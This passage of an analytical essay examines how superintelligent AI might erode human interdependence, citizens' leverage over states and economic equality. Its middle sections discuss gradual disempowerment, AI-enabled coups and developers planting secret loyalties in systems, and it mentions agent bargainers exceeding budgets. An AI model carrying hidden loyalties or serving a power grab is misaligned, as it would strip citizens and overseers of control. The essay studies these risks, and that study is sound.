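*Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams, takes this worry much further. Williams thinks the greatest effects of AI will come from superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well, not from hostile machines that threaten human survival. People now depend on each other for work, knowledge, care and company, and that dependence will shrink as the tools get better at providing these things.

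Applied to institutions, the argument is that people put up with the meetings, compromises and dull neighbours partly because they need what other people provide. If they stop needing it, they have less reason to take part. For example, a village school might cost €300,000 a year to run and charge €3,000 for each of its 100 pupils. If the families of 40 pupils decide that an AI tutor teaches better and leave, and the running costs stay the same, the fee for the other 60 rises to €5,000. More families then leave, and eventually the school closes. Every child may be learning more, but the village has lost the place where parents used to meet, although nobody wanted the school to close.

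This has some historical support. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam documented a long decline in American clubs, churches and civic groups, and attributed perhaps a quarter of it to television and other electronic entertainment. Television replaced only other people's company in the evenings, but a superintelligent tool could also replace their advice and labour.

People don't keep institutions only for the services they provide. Many churchgoers could find better sermons online, and supporters of a struggling football club could watch better football elsewhere. They stay because the institution is theirs and the people in it know them. AI tutors might even help a village school, if parents stopped judging the school on exam results and valued it as a place for children to make friends.

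The Nordic countries suggest that people can need particular people less without losing trust in others. Their welfare states help to pay for childcare, university and old age, which has made citizens unusually independent of their relatives and neighbours. Yet Danes, Norwegians and Swedes are among the most likely people in the world to say that most others can be trusted, and they trust their institutions more than most people do. Those who think trust depends on mutual need can answer that Nordic citizens still depend on one another as taxpayers, nurses and teachers, and that only personal dependence has shrunk. Superintelligent tools might remove the impersonal kind too, which no country has tried.

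People also need institutions to protect them from each other, and better tools would not remove that need. Two towns that share a river may no longer trade or share a school, but one can still take the other's water, and could take it faster with a superintelligent system managing its pumps. The towns would want an authority to settle their disputes, and it would need enough support from both for its rulings to be followed. They might, however, prefer a superintelligent system they both trusted over a human judge. The court would then keep its powers, but people would trust the software rather than the judges.

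## Whether states would still depend on their citizens

If people need each other less, their governments might need them less too. States currently rely on citizens to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so a government that angers too many of them soon struggles to function. The argument's fourth premise, that institutions change as systems take over from people, has its most far-reaching consequences for this dependence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose nearly all influence over the state even if no AI system tried to seize power and every system did what its owner asked.

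### Gradual disempowerment

Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways: by deliberately steering them, and by doing the work and thinking that the systems need.
3. If the systems need less human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
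4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to support themselves.

Explicit control is the deliberate steering in the second claim, and includes voting, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from the system's need for people. A dictator who never holds an election still needs miners, taxpayers and prison guards, and has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

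They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have less and less say. Suppose people once received all the income in an economy. If the economy grows twentyfold while their total income doubles, they are richer but receive only a tenth of all income. The paper compares this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people than ever, but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because the state treats them as a nuisance.

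### One state, step by step

Imagine a country whose government raises 100 billion a year, mostly from wages. AI then takes over most jobs, the economy grows, and the government taxes the profits of the companies that own the systems. Its revenue might change like this:

| Source of revenue (billions) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 10 |
| Taxes on purchases | 25 | 20 |
| Taxes on company profits | 15 | 170 |
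| Total | 100 | 200 |

Citizens now have less leverage over the government, though it can spend twice as much and they may be delighted. If a tenth of the workforce stopped working for a year in protest, the government would lose 0.5% of its revenue in wage taxes, compared with 6% before. If an AI company that paid a fifth of the profit taxes threatened to leave, the government would risk losing 17%. The 20 billion from taxes on purchases gives citizens less leverage than it seems to, because people who live on a state allowance pay those taxes with money the government gave them.

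Taxing wages also takes cooperation. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) summarises one view, that citizens comply voluntarily in exchange for public goods and institutions they consider legitimate. A government can't easily force 30 million people to declare their income honestly, but it could audit ten AI companies without the public's cooperation.

Next, the government automates its offices. Officials apply even rigid laws with some discretion, whereas AI systems, if successfully controlled, would not build up power of their own or object on grounds of conscience. Many rulers would see that as an advantage. When thousands of officials have to carry out an order, any of them might refuse, although this check is unreliable. Those who ran Robodebt, for example, had legal advice against it and went ahead.

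Citizens would lose leverage from refusing to cooperate if the government automated its services and security forces. If the government closed half the hospitals today, nurses and train drivers might strike, and the police might hesitate to clear the streets. An automated government could keep operating through the strike, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that surveillance might let it stop protests before they put pressure on anyone.

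Elections could continue, and politicians would still formally decide, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections also depend partly on people being willing to enforce the result. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, she loses power because officials, police and soldiers stop obeying her. If software does their jobs, whether she loses power depends on whose instructions the software follows.

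### How economic power spreads to law and culture

A company that replaces its workers with AI has money to spend on keeping the practice legal. It can lobby for rules that allow AI in more occupations, fund sympathetic politicians, and run advertisements that portray people who insist on a human doctor as old-fashioned. If this works, the company replaces more workers and has more to spend. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence public policy and attitudes to smoking. Existing law already favours replacement to some extent, because employers have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but face few equivalent costs for AI.

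Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. If the state made up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an allowance, it would gain economic leverage over its citizens, who used to have leverage over it through their taxes. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would need power over what they read and watch, and could use that power against its critics.

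These links between systems don't by themselves favour decline. The paper describes them as "agnostic to human values", so voters who still control the state could use it to restore their economic position, just as companies could use their money to capture the state. The expectation of decline comes from the third claim, that all the systems will come to depend less on people at roughly the same time. If the state still needed its citizens for another thirty years, it could use that time to correct the economy.

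### Whether states listened because they needed people

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers who wanted to fight wars had to get money and men from their subjects, and often had to bargain for them. Parliaments and rights grew partly out of those bargains. Sweden is a later example. It introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", and parliament gave nearly all men the vote within the decade.

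David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the point more strongly in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI. He argued that democracy came from competition between nations rather than from moral enlightenment, which would mean it could disappear if undemocratic states became better competitors.

But dependence has not always brought people power. Tilly himself described rulers who relied mainly on coercion, as in Russia, where the state needed peasants for grain and soldiers but kept most of them in serfdom until 1861. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers. Today Qatar and the United Arab Emirates rely on foreigners for most of their labour and give them few political rights, while citizens, whose work the economy needs much less, have well-paid public jobs and free health care. A government can deport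 a foreign builder and hire another. People have leverage only if they can withhold something the state can't easily get elsewhere, and if most of them can do so together.

Governments also look after some people they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. Switzerland gave women the vote in national elections in 1971 without requiring them to serve in the army. But pensioners and Swiss women lived in states that still depended on most adults, and they may have benefited from institutions sustained by other people's leverage. The examples show that existing democratic institutions can protect people who have little leverage of their own, but not whether those institutions would survive if nobody had any.

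The evidence on education is mixed too. Kulveit and colleagues treat mass schooling as a response to states' need for capable citizens. But a 2022 article they cite, by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, suggests another motive. She found that governments expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach people obedience. A state that depends on its citizens may therefore serve them or train them not to resist.

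### Oil revenue and democracy

The nearest thing to a test comes from "rentier states", which get much of their money from a source such as oil instead of from their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to have more authoritarian governments, even outside the Middle East. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend freely, which reduces demands for political representation. They can also pay for more policing and repression. And oil can make a country rich without the changes in education and occupations that usually help people organise.

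Comparisons between countries can mislead, because countries with oil may differ from the rest in other ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared mainly from the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and began to collect most of the profits. If that is right, the harm depends on who receives the money, and governments that lived off taxes on AI might become less democratic too.

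*Position* (2026) applies the comparison, arguing that governments should tax AI, based on the amount of text that models process, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong at least for Saudi and Omani citizens. The Gulf monarchies are better evidence for relative disempowerment, since their citizens live comfortably but cannot vote their rulers out.

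Norway is the usual counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. One reason is that by then Norway had held competitive elections for generations, and its courts, press and civil service were used to telling governments what they couldn't do. It also puts its oil income into a fund and normally spends only a small percentage of the fund's value each year, so Norwegians still pay high taxes and expect to know where the money goes. But starting out as a democracy doesn't guarantee that a country will remain one. Venezuela had elected governments and oil for four decades before its democracy decayed, though historians disagree about how much oil was to blame.

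Most countries that expect to develop advanced AI, apart from China, already have democratic institutions, as Norway did before its oil money arrived. Oil replaced some of Norway's tax revenue, but Norway still needed people to teach, nurse, police the streets and defend the border. Superintelligent systems could do all of that work too, so oil tests only part of the argument. Norway's experience therefore doesn't show that democracy would withstand AI revenue, and the wider evidence on oil is too disputed to show that AI revenue would undermine it.

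### Staff who cannot refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more deliberate danger than gradual disempowerment, which nobody needs to plan. A small group trying to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of such troops, a group planning a coup would no longer need their cooperation.

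If a coup needs 20 army units to obey, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If software that always obeys replaces 18 of the units, the chance rises to 81%. Real units don't decide independently, because one unit's refusal encourages others. Leaders can also replace those who refuse. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government found other commanders. It could do so only because enough officers were still willing to obey.

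Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a small group could get such staff. A head of state could order systems that are openly loyal to him. A developer could build in a secret loyalty that would remain after the army bought the system. Or a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to systems far better than anybody else's. The authors recommend that developers train systems to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit systems for hidden loyalties, and that no small group be able to use the most powerful systems alone.

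Automation could make a coup harder. A plotter whose general refuses to help can look for another, but if every military system runs the same software and that software rejects unlawful orders, no other system will carry them out. The same uniformity would be disastrous if the software obeyed him.

A coup leaves someone in charge, but in the full version of gradual disempowerment even presidents and chief executives lose control. Davidson doubts this version in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would let competition push them aside if AI systems do what their owners want. They could ask truthful advisers where events were heading and agree among themselves to stop. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either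 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He does accept that states might stop serving ordinary citizens, leaving power with officials, executives and owners of capital.

Jan Kulveit, writing only for himself in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, agrees that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely. A ministry that automates its offices purely to save money also removes people who might have refused an unlawful order ten years later. The two accounts disagree about whether the elite would eventually lose power too, but this matters less to most citizens, who lose power first in both.

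### Organised resistance

People would presumably resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios describe society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the risks worse and assume roughly the same path everywhere. He expects a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and movements of people who have lost work or autonomy. The outcome could differ greatly between the European Union, with its tradition of social protection, and China, where the Communist Party controls the economy and public debate more tightly.

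Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that superintelligence is coming could provoke unrest or strict laws that prevent it. He calls such a break a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before any technological one.

This is a fair criticism of the paper's emphasis, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, regulation and taxes on AI. They expect companies and states that limit their use of AI to fall behind those that don't, so they regard most limits as stopgaps unless countries act together. If only a few countries resisted, the states with the strongest economies might be those whose citizens had the least power.

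The historical examples give Jedlička less support than he needs. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, faced thousands of troops and a law that made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the machines stayed. Hollywood's writers did much better in 2023, when a strike of almost five months won them limits on the use of AI. But the studios gave way because they still needed writers. If AI could have written the scripts to the same standard, the strike might have saved the studios money. Resistance seems to work best while people are hard to replace, as one would expect if the gradual argument is right. Jedlička does establish that nobody should assume people will wait until they are easy to replace before they resist. Affected workers now include lawyers and programmers, who are better placed to organise than most weavers were.

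### Acting before the leverage is gone

Davidson thinks the slow pace of the process is a reason for optimism. A coup may succeed before anyone can respond, but a gradual loss of influence gives people years to study the problem, with AI to help them. While the state still needed them, voters could demand public ownership of AI companies or ban fully automated police forces, and courts could enforce those rules.

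Kulveit argues in his post that such proposals often resemble a shell game. When he says people may lose economic power, someone says the state will redistribute the profits. When he says the state may stop listening, someone says democratic culture will prevent it. When he says culture may drift too, someone suggests an economic or political fix. Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they can rely on whichever system isn't being discussed.

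Citizens' leverage could also shrink while they waited for reform. If it halved every five years and a constitutional reform took ten, only a quarter of it would remain when the reform passed. They would then have to defend the reform with less leverage every year. Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment to about half of what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could vote him out, and the dividend survived because it was popular and politicians feared a backlash. A legal right to a share of AI profits would be worth having, but citizens would need similar power over politicians to protect it.

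### Systems that work for citizens

More hopefully, faithful AI systems might increase people's control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests giving everyone a system that represents their political interests. If a government published a 2,000-page budget bill today, a few lobbyists would read the parts that concern them, and almost nobody else would read any of it. With a good AI adviser, a nurse could learn within a minute that clause 614 would cut her pension, find the 40,000 other people it affected, and write to her representative with them that evening. She might then have more explicit control than any voter has had before.

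Kulveit and colleagues, who are on the other side of the debate, also list AI delegates for citizens among their remedies. But Kulveit questions whom the systems would serve. The more capable a system is, the more likely a powerful company or a government built it, so it will probably reflect that institution's interests at least partly. He argues that individuals would already have had to gain a great deal of power for each citizen to have an equally capable and faithful system.

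A citizen might not notice if her adviser served her badly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that deferring to AI is not a problem in itself, but becomes one when it distorts a person's picture of reality or leads her to value judgements that aren't her own. An adviser that persuaded the nurse to care less about her pension would weaken her politically while appearing to help.

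Even a perfect adviser would strengthen only explicit control. The nurse would know exactly what the government was doing, but she would still need it to obey the law and count her vote. The same dependence weakens Davidson's economic argument that people would remain powerful because they, not the machines, would own the capital. An owner who can't work or fight depends on the state to enforce her property rights. Wealth can also fail to preserve influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But they lost it slowly and remained comfortable, a better outcome than the absolute version of the argument predicts.

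Faithful systems would help most if they worked inside the state as well as for individuals. An automated tax office that refused to act against a court ruling would protect people even if they had no way to threaten the government. Whether citizens could keep control once the state no longer needed them would depend heavily on building such systems while voters can still insist on them.

### What would tell the views apart

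All of these accounts are compatible with the present, in which voters matter, companies lobby and some workers protest. They differ about what would happen once states could manage without most people:

| What to watch | Gradual disempowerment | Power for a few | Citizens keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy after wage taxes shrink | Drifts from what voters want, and eventually from what leaders want | Follows the wishes of a few leaders or owners | Still responds to voters |
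| Campaigns by workers whom AI can replace | Win short delays at most | Succeed only if leaders agree | Win lasting limits |
| An opposition victory | Changes the ministers but little else | Leaders may refuse to leave | Changes policy |
| An attempt to take a task back from AI | Fails even if leaders want it | Succeeds if leaders want it | Succeeds if voters want it |

The second row could provide evidence first, because AI will be able to replace some occupations years before others. If translators won protections as durable as those of surgeons, who are much harder to replace, that would be evidence against the idea that people's influence depends on their usefulness. It wouldn't be conclusive, because translators could still rely on the votes of people the state needed.

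Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of national income that goes to AI, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would show how far AI had replaced people. They would be weaker evidence of whether people had lost influence, since a country could automate half its government and still do what its voters asked. To measure influence, researchers would need to compare what different groups wanted with what governments did, and see whether ordinary citizens got their way less often in the countries that relied on them least.

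The last row is the easiest to test directly, because governments can rehearse taking a task back, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests. For example, a government could switch off its automated pension system for a week every year and have officials make the payments. If the officials could no longer do it, the government would find out while some of the people who used to do the work were still available to teach them.

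## Whether inequality would persist

Citizens who kept control of an automated state would still have to decide how to divide what the machines produced. Some economists expect nearly all income to go to the machines' owners. Others think taxes could prevent this fairly cheaply, or that it would hardly matter if everybody had plenty. They often have different kinds of inequality in mind.

### Income, wealth, status and influence

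AI could narrow income gaps between workers while widening gaps in wealth and political influence. Suppose a surgeon earns three times as much as a nurse, and an heiress owns shares in a robotics company. If AI takes over surgery and most of nursing, and the government pays every adult the same allowance, the surgeon and the nurse will have nearly equal incomes. But if the heiress's shares rise to twenty times their former value, wealth will be much less equal. The surgeon will lose the status that came with a rare skill, while the nurse may gain some because patients still like her company. If the heiress can finance an election campaign and the other two can't, she will also gain political influence.

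Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. Most people's claim on the economy is therefore their ability to work, and superintelligence threatens that claim.

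### What happens when the labour share falls

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work, and the rest goes to those who own capital such as machines, buildings and companies. Suppose the richest tenth of the population receives 35% of labour income and 70% of capital income. If the labour share is 60%, the richest tenth's share of all income is 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 70%, or 49%. If the labour share falls to 10%, their share rises to 0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 70%, or 66.5%. Their share rises because capital income, which is more unequal, now makes up most of the total, even though neither kind of income has become more unequal.

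The income share of the bottom 90% falls from 51% to 33.5%. They are worse off in absolute terms only if the economy grows by less than 52% in the meantime. If the economy triples, their income nearly doubles, while the top tenth's income quadruples.

A government could tax capital income and pay the proceeds out equally to everyone. The table gives the top tenth's share of income with and without a 30% tax, assuming the tax doesn't shrink the economy.

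| Labour share | No tax | 30% tax, paid out equally |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49.0% | 41.8% |
| 30% | 59.5% | 46.9% |
| 10% | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| 0% | 70.0% | 52.0% |

With a labour share of 10%, a tax of about 32% would return the top tenth's share to its original 49%. That rate is well within the range people already pay on wages. The 30% tax would also give each person an allowance worth 27% of the average income, whether or not they work. If the economy had tripled, that allowance would equal 81% of the old average income.

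These results depend heavily on who owns the capital. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest tenth of American households own 93% of household-owned public shares. If the top tenth received 93% of capital income instead of 70%, and labour's share of income were 10%, the top tenth would receive 87% of all income. Bringing that back to 49% would take a tax of 51%. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, and Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or computers.

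### Whether the labour share would collapse

The calculation does not estimate how likely such a fall is. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model machines that can do everything a worker does. At first, each new machine moves income from workers to the owners of older kinds of capital. Suppose a town has 100 delivery drivers and 100 vans, and 50 robot drivers arrive. There are now 150 drivers for 100 vans, so drivers' pay falls and the rent on a van rises.

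In the long run, factories can make as many machine workers as anybody wants, so growth is limited by a resource nobody can make more of, such as land. The owners of that resource then collect all the gains from progress. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a government could tax away enough of these gains to leave everyone better off without slowing the economy, because a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land.

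They also answer the complaint that such a tax interferes with the market. If people could have insured themselves against automation before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, most would have done so, and the inventors would now be paying the workers. Nobody sold that insurance, because nobody can write a contract about a machine that hasn't been invented yet. Redistribution gives workers roughly what the insurance would have paid.

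The conclusion depends on redistribution being cheap and the government being willing to do it, and Korinek and Stiglitz leave the politics aside. They say that when redistribution costs too much, it is rational for those who lose from progress to oppose it. They are much more pessimistic about superhuman intelligence, whether in machines or in enhanced people, because it could claim a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary humans below subsistence.

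*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality is probably supplementary. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, AI takes over all bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it.

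Wages don't fall to zero in this model, because computing power always has other uses. If it takes €40 of computing to replace an hour of an accountant's work, nobody will pay her more than €40 an hour, but clients will pay her up to €40 because hiring her frees the computers for something else. Her pay stays near that ceiling while the economy keeps growing. If total wages rose from 60 to 90 while national income rose from 100 to 1,800, the labour share would fall from 60% to 5%.

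Restrepo argues that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to their old jobs, they would produce as much as they used to earn. But in a competitive economy, people already work where they add most to output, so moving the group can't raise the total. They must therefore have been earning at least as much before the move.

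This argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land and electricity, data centres might outbid it for both. The argument also applies only to the total, so an individual worker's wage can still drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with her skill could do.

Trammell and Patel make the most pessimistic argument about wealth. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough people to use them, so when the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. But they think this correction will disappear once robots can use the hammers, and inequality will then keep growing as Piketty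 claimed.

Small differences then compound. If one family's fortune grows by 8% a year and another's by 6%, the ratio between them grows two and a half times in 50 years and more than six times in a century. This would stop if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, but Trammell and Patel think the rich will probably keep saving at higher rates and earning higher returns. Even if everyone had equally good investment advice, people who persistently saved more would pull further ahead. Returns are also unlikely to be equal, because the fastest-growing companies often stay private, where only large investors can buy in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how that make their underused workers more productive.

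In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that a labour share of zero requires extreme assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep accumulating for ever. Capital will keep accumulating only if a new machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value plus the return savers demand. Fast progress makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new hardware must always earn more than 33% a year, however many machines already exist.

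This is a good objection to the endpoint, but it does less to answer the worry about inequality, because Albrecht accepts that capital's share could reach 70% and then settle. In the illustration above, a 70% share would already give the top tenth 59.5% of income.

The American think tank ITIF (2026) considers even a large and lasting fall in the labour share highly unlikely, because it expects displaced workers to move into new occupations as they have before. History supports this view. In *AI and the Human Condition* (Stratechery), the analyst Ben Thompson writes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and 1% did two centuries later, and that new kinds of work replaced farming. But those workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. A superintelligence with capable robots would leave no jobs of that kind, so any new jobs would have to be ones that customers want a person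 to do.

Thompson thinks there would be plenty of these. He expects people to prefer human art, company and conversation because they are human, much as they prefer human chess players. If customers spent enough on such things to keep the labour share at 30%, inequality would rise much less than if that share fell to 10%. But his main example is podcasting, where a few stars earn fortunes and most people earn nothing. If work of that kind replaced nursing and accountancy, the top tenth might receive far more than 35% of labour income.

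### What to tax

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide because investors would otherwise move their money. Moving it would become much easier if capital earned higher returns. In their example, an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and she sends all new investment to the other. If her capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade for the other country to hold twice as much of it as the country that raised its tax. If her capital earns 100% a year, this happens within a year.

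Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying much of such a tax even if every country adopted it. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If the government takes half of the return, they will invest only in machines that earn at least 10% before tax. Firms then buy fewer machines, workers produce less, and wages fall. He thinks the self-replicating, mobile capital that Trammell and Patel describe would respond to taxes especially strongly.

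Whether workers lose overall also depends on how the government uses the tax revenue. In the earlier illustration, a 30% tax paid out equally gives the lower nine-tenths a net gain of 7.2% of national income when the labour share is 60%. Their wages are 39% of national income, so a wage fall of about 18% would cancel the gain. When the labour share is 10%, their net gain is 16.2% of national income and their wages are only 6.5%, so they would still gain even if they lost all their wages, unless the tax also shrank the rest of the economy a great deal. Albrecht's warning is therefore most useful for the period before machines replace most workers, which is the period he says he is writing about.

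A tax on spending would discourage investment less. Korinek and Lockwood find in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that consumption taxes may become a main source of revenue once AI displaces labour. They think a tax on human consumption might later raise too little if autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources, and governments would then have to tax the systems directly.

A consumption tax also does not tax wealth itself. An owner who reinvests everything pays nothing until she spends, and her fortune keeps growing. This is fine if the only concern is living standards, but it does not address the worry that very rich people can buy newspapers and elections.

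The land tax that Korinek and Stiglitz's model favours has a different limit, which is that a government can't take more from a resource than it earns. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5%, and expect it to approach 100% only when solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the planet. Land might eventually be the right thing to tax, but wages could disappear long before then.

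### Cheap advice for everyone

The strongest reason to expect more equality is that good advice would become cheap. Today a landlord can pay a lawyer €300 an hour to write a lease, while the tenant signs it without advice. A child whose parents can afford a private tutor learns algebra more easily than one whose parents can't. If a superintelligent lawyer, doctor and tutor cost a few euros a month, the poor would gain more than the rich, who already have good human ones.

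Early experiments with language models supported this. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks. ChatGPT cut their time by 40% and helped the weaker writers most. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found a similar pattern among more than 5,000 customer-support workers. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, and novices gained far more than the best workers, who improved very little.

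Advice from AI has not always narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor and found that it helped those who were already doing well but made the weaker ones do worse. The owners all used the same mentor, so the difference probably came from what they asked it and which suggestions they followed.

These experiments are now dated because they used much weaker systems. Most participants also already had the job or business they needed help with, so the experiments couldn't show whom employers would hire. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of their older colleagues held up. If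 an assistant makes novices nearly as good as veterans, firms may also decide they need fewer novices.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on average earnings or hours.

Automation's effect on wages may depend more on which tasks it takes over than on how many. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson studied four decades of change in American occupations. When automation removed an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work required more expertise, so wages rose and fewer people could do the job. Wages fell and more people could do the job when automation removed the expert tasks. A superintelligence would remove both kinds of task. Brilliant accountants would then have less of an advantage over mediocre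 ones, because clients would need neither, and whether people own capital would matter much more.

### Bargaining through unequal advisers

Cheap advice makes people more equal when they use it to solve a problem, but not necessarily when they use it against each other. A patient's diagnosis is just as useful to her even if her neighbour has a better doctor. But the outcome of a lease dispute depends on whether the tenant's adviser is as good as the landlord's.

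In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got significantly better deals than others for the people they represented, and some exceeded their budgets. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market of AI agents and found that buyers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of having a better product. A business that could afford more computing power might therefore win customers by answering first, although better-designed agents would presumably wait for a second offer.

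Small disadvantages add up. A household that spends €30,000 a year and pays 2% too much because its adviser is slightly worse loses €600 annually. The companies it buys from can also spread the cost of a negotiating system across many customers. An insurer with two million customers could spend €10 million on such a system, or €5 per customer, while a single customer who spent €5 would get something much weaker. Customers could pool their money by using an adviser that served millions of households, but that adviser would need to refuse commissions from the insurer.

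Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good investment advice from AI, but someone with a billion dollars to invest can spend a million on advice and use only 0.1% of the money. If more computing power keeps leading to better investments, the rich will keep earning higher returns.

Extra computing power might stop helping at some point. A simple program can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a data centre can do no better, but in chess a stronger engine still beats a weaker one. If most leases and insurance policies resemble noughts and crosses, a basic adviser would be enough for them, and the argument that these systems reduce inequality would hold. Lawsuits between large companies are probably more like chess. Where fairness matters most, such as in a custody hearing, a court could require both parents to use the same system with the same amount of computing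 power.

### What abundance cannot supply

Some inequality would persist however much the economy produced. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than other people or on a supply that nobody can expand. A spectator who stands on tiptoe, for example, sees better only if the people in front don't do the same. Similarly, a superintelligence could give every child an excellent education but could not make them all the best in the class.

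Growth can even put such goods further out of reach. Suppose a bay has 100 houses with a sea view, and their price rises in line with the top tenth's income. In the earlier example, the economy triples while the labour share falls to 10%, so the price roughly quadruples. Everyone else's income only doubles, so a family saving for one of the houses is further from affording it, even though the family can buy twice as much of nearly everything else. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but not the prices of ordinary family homes around Kansas City.

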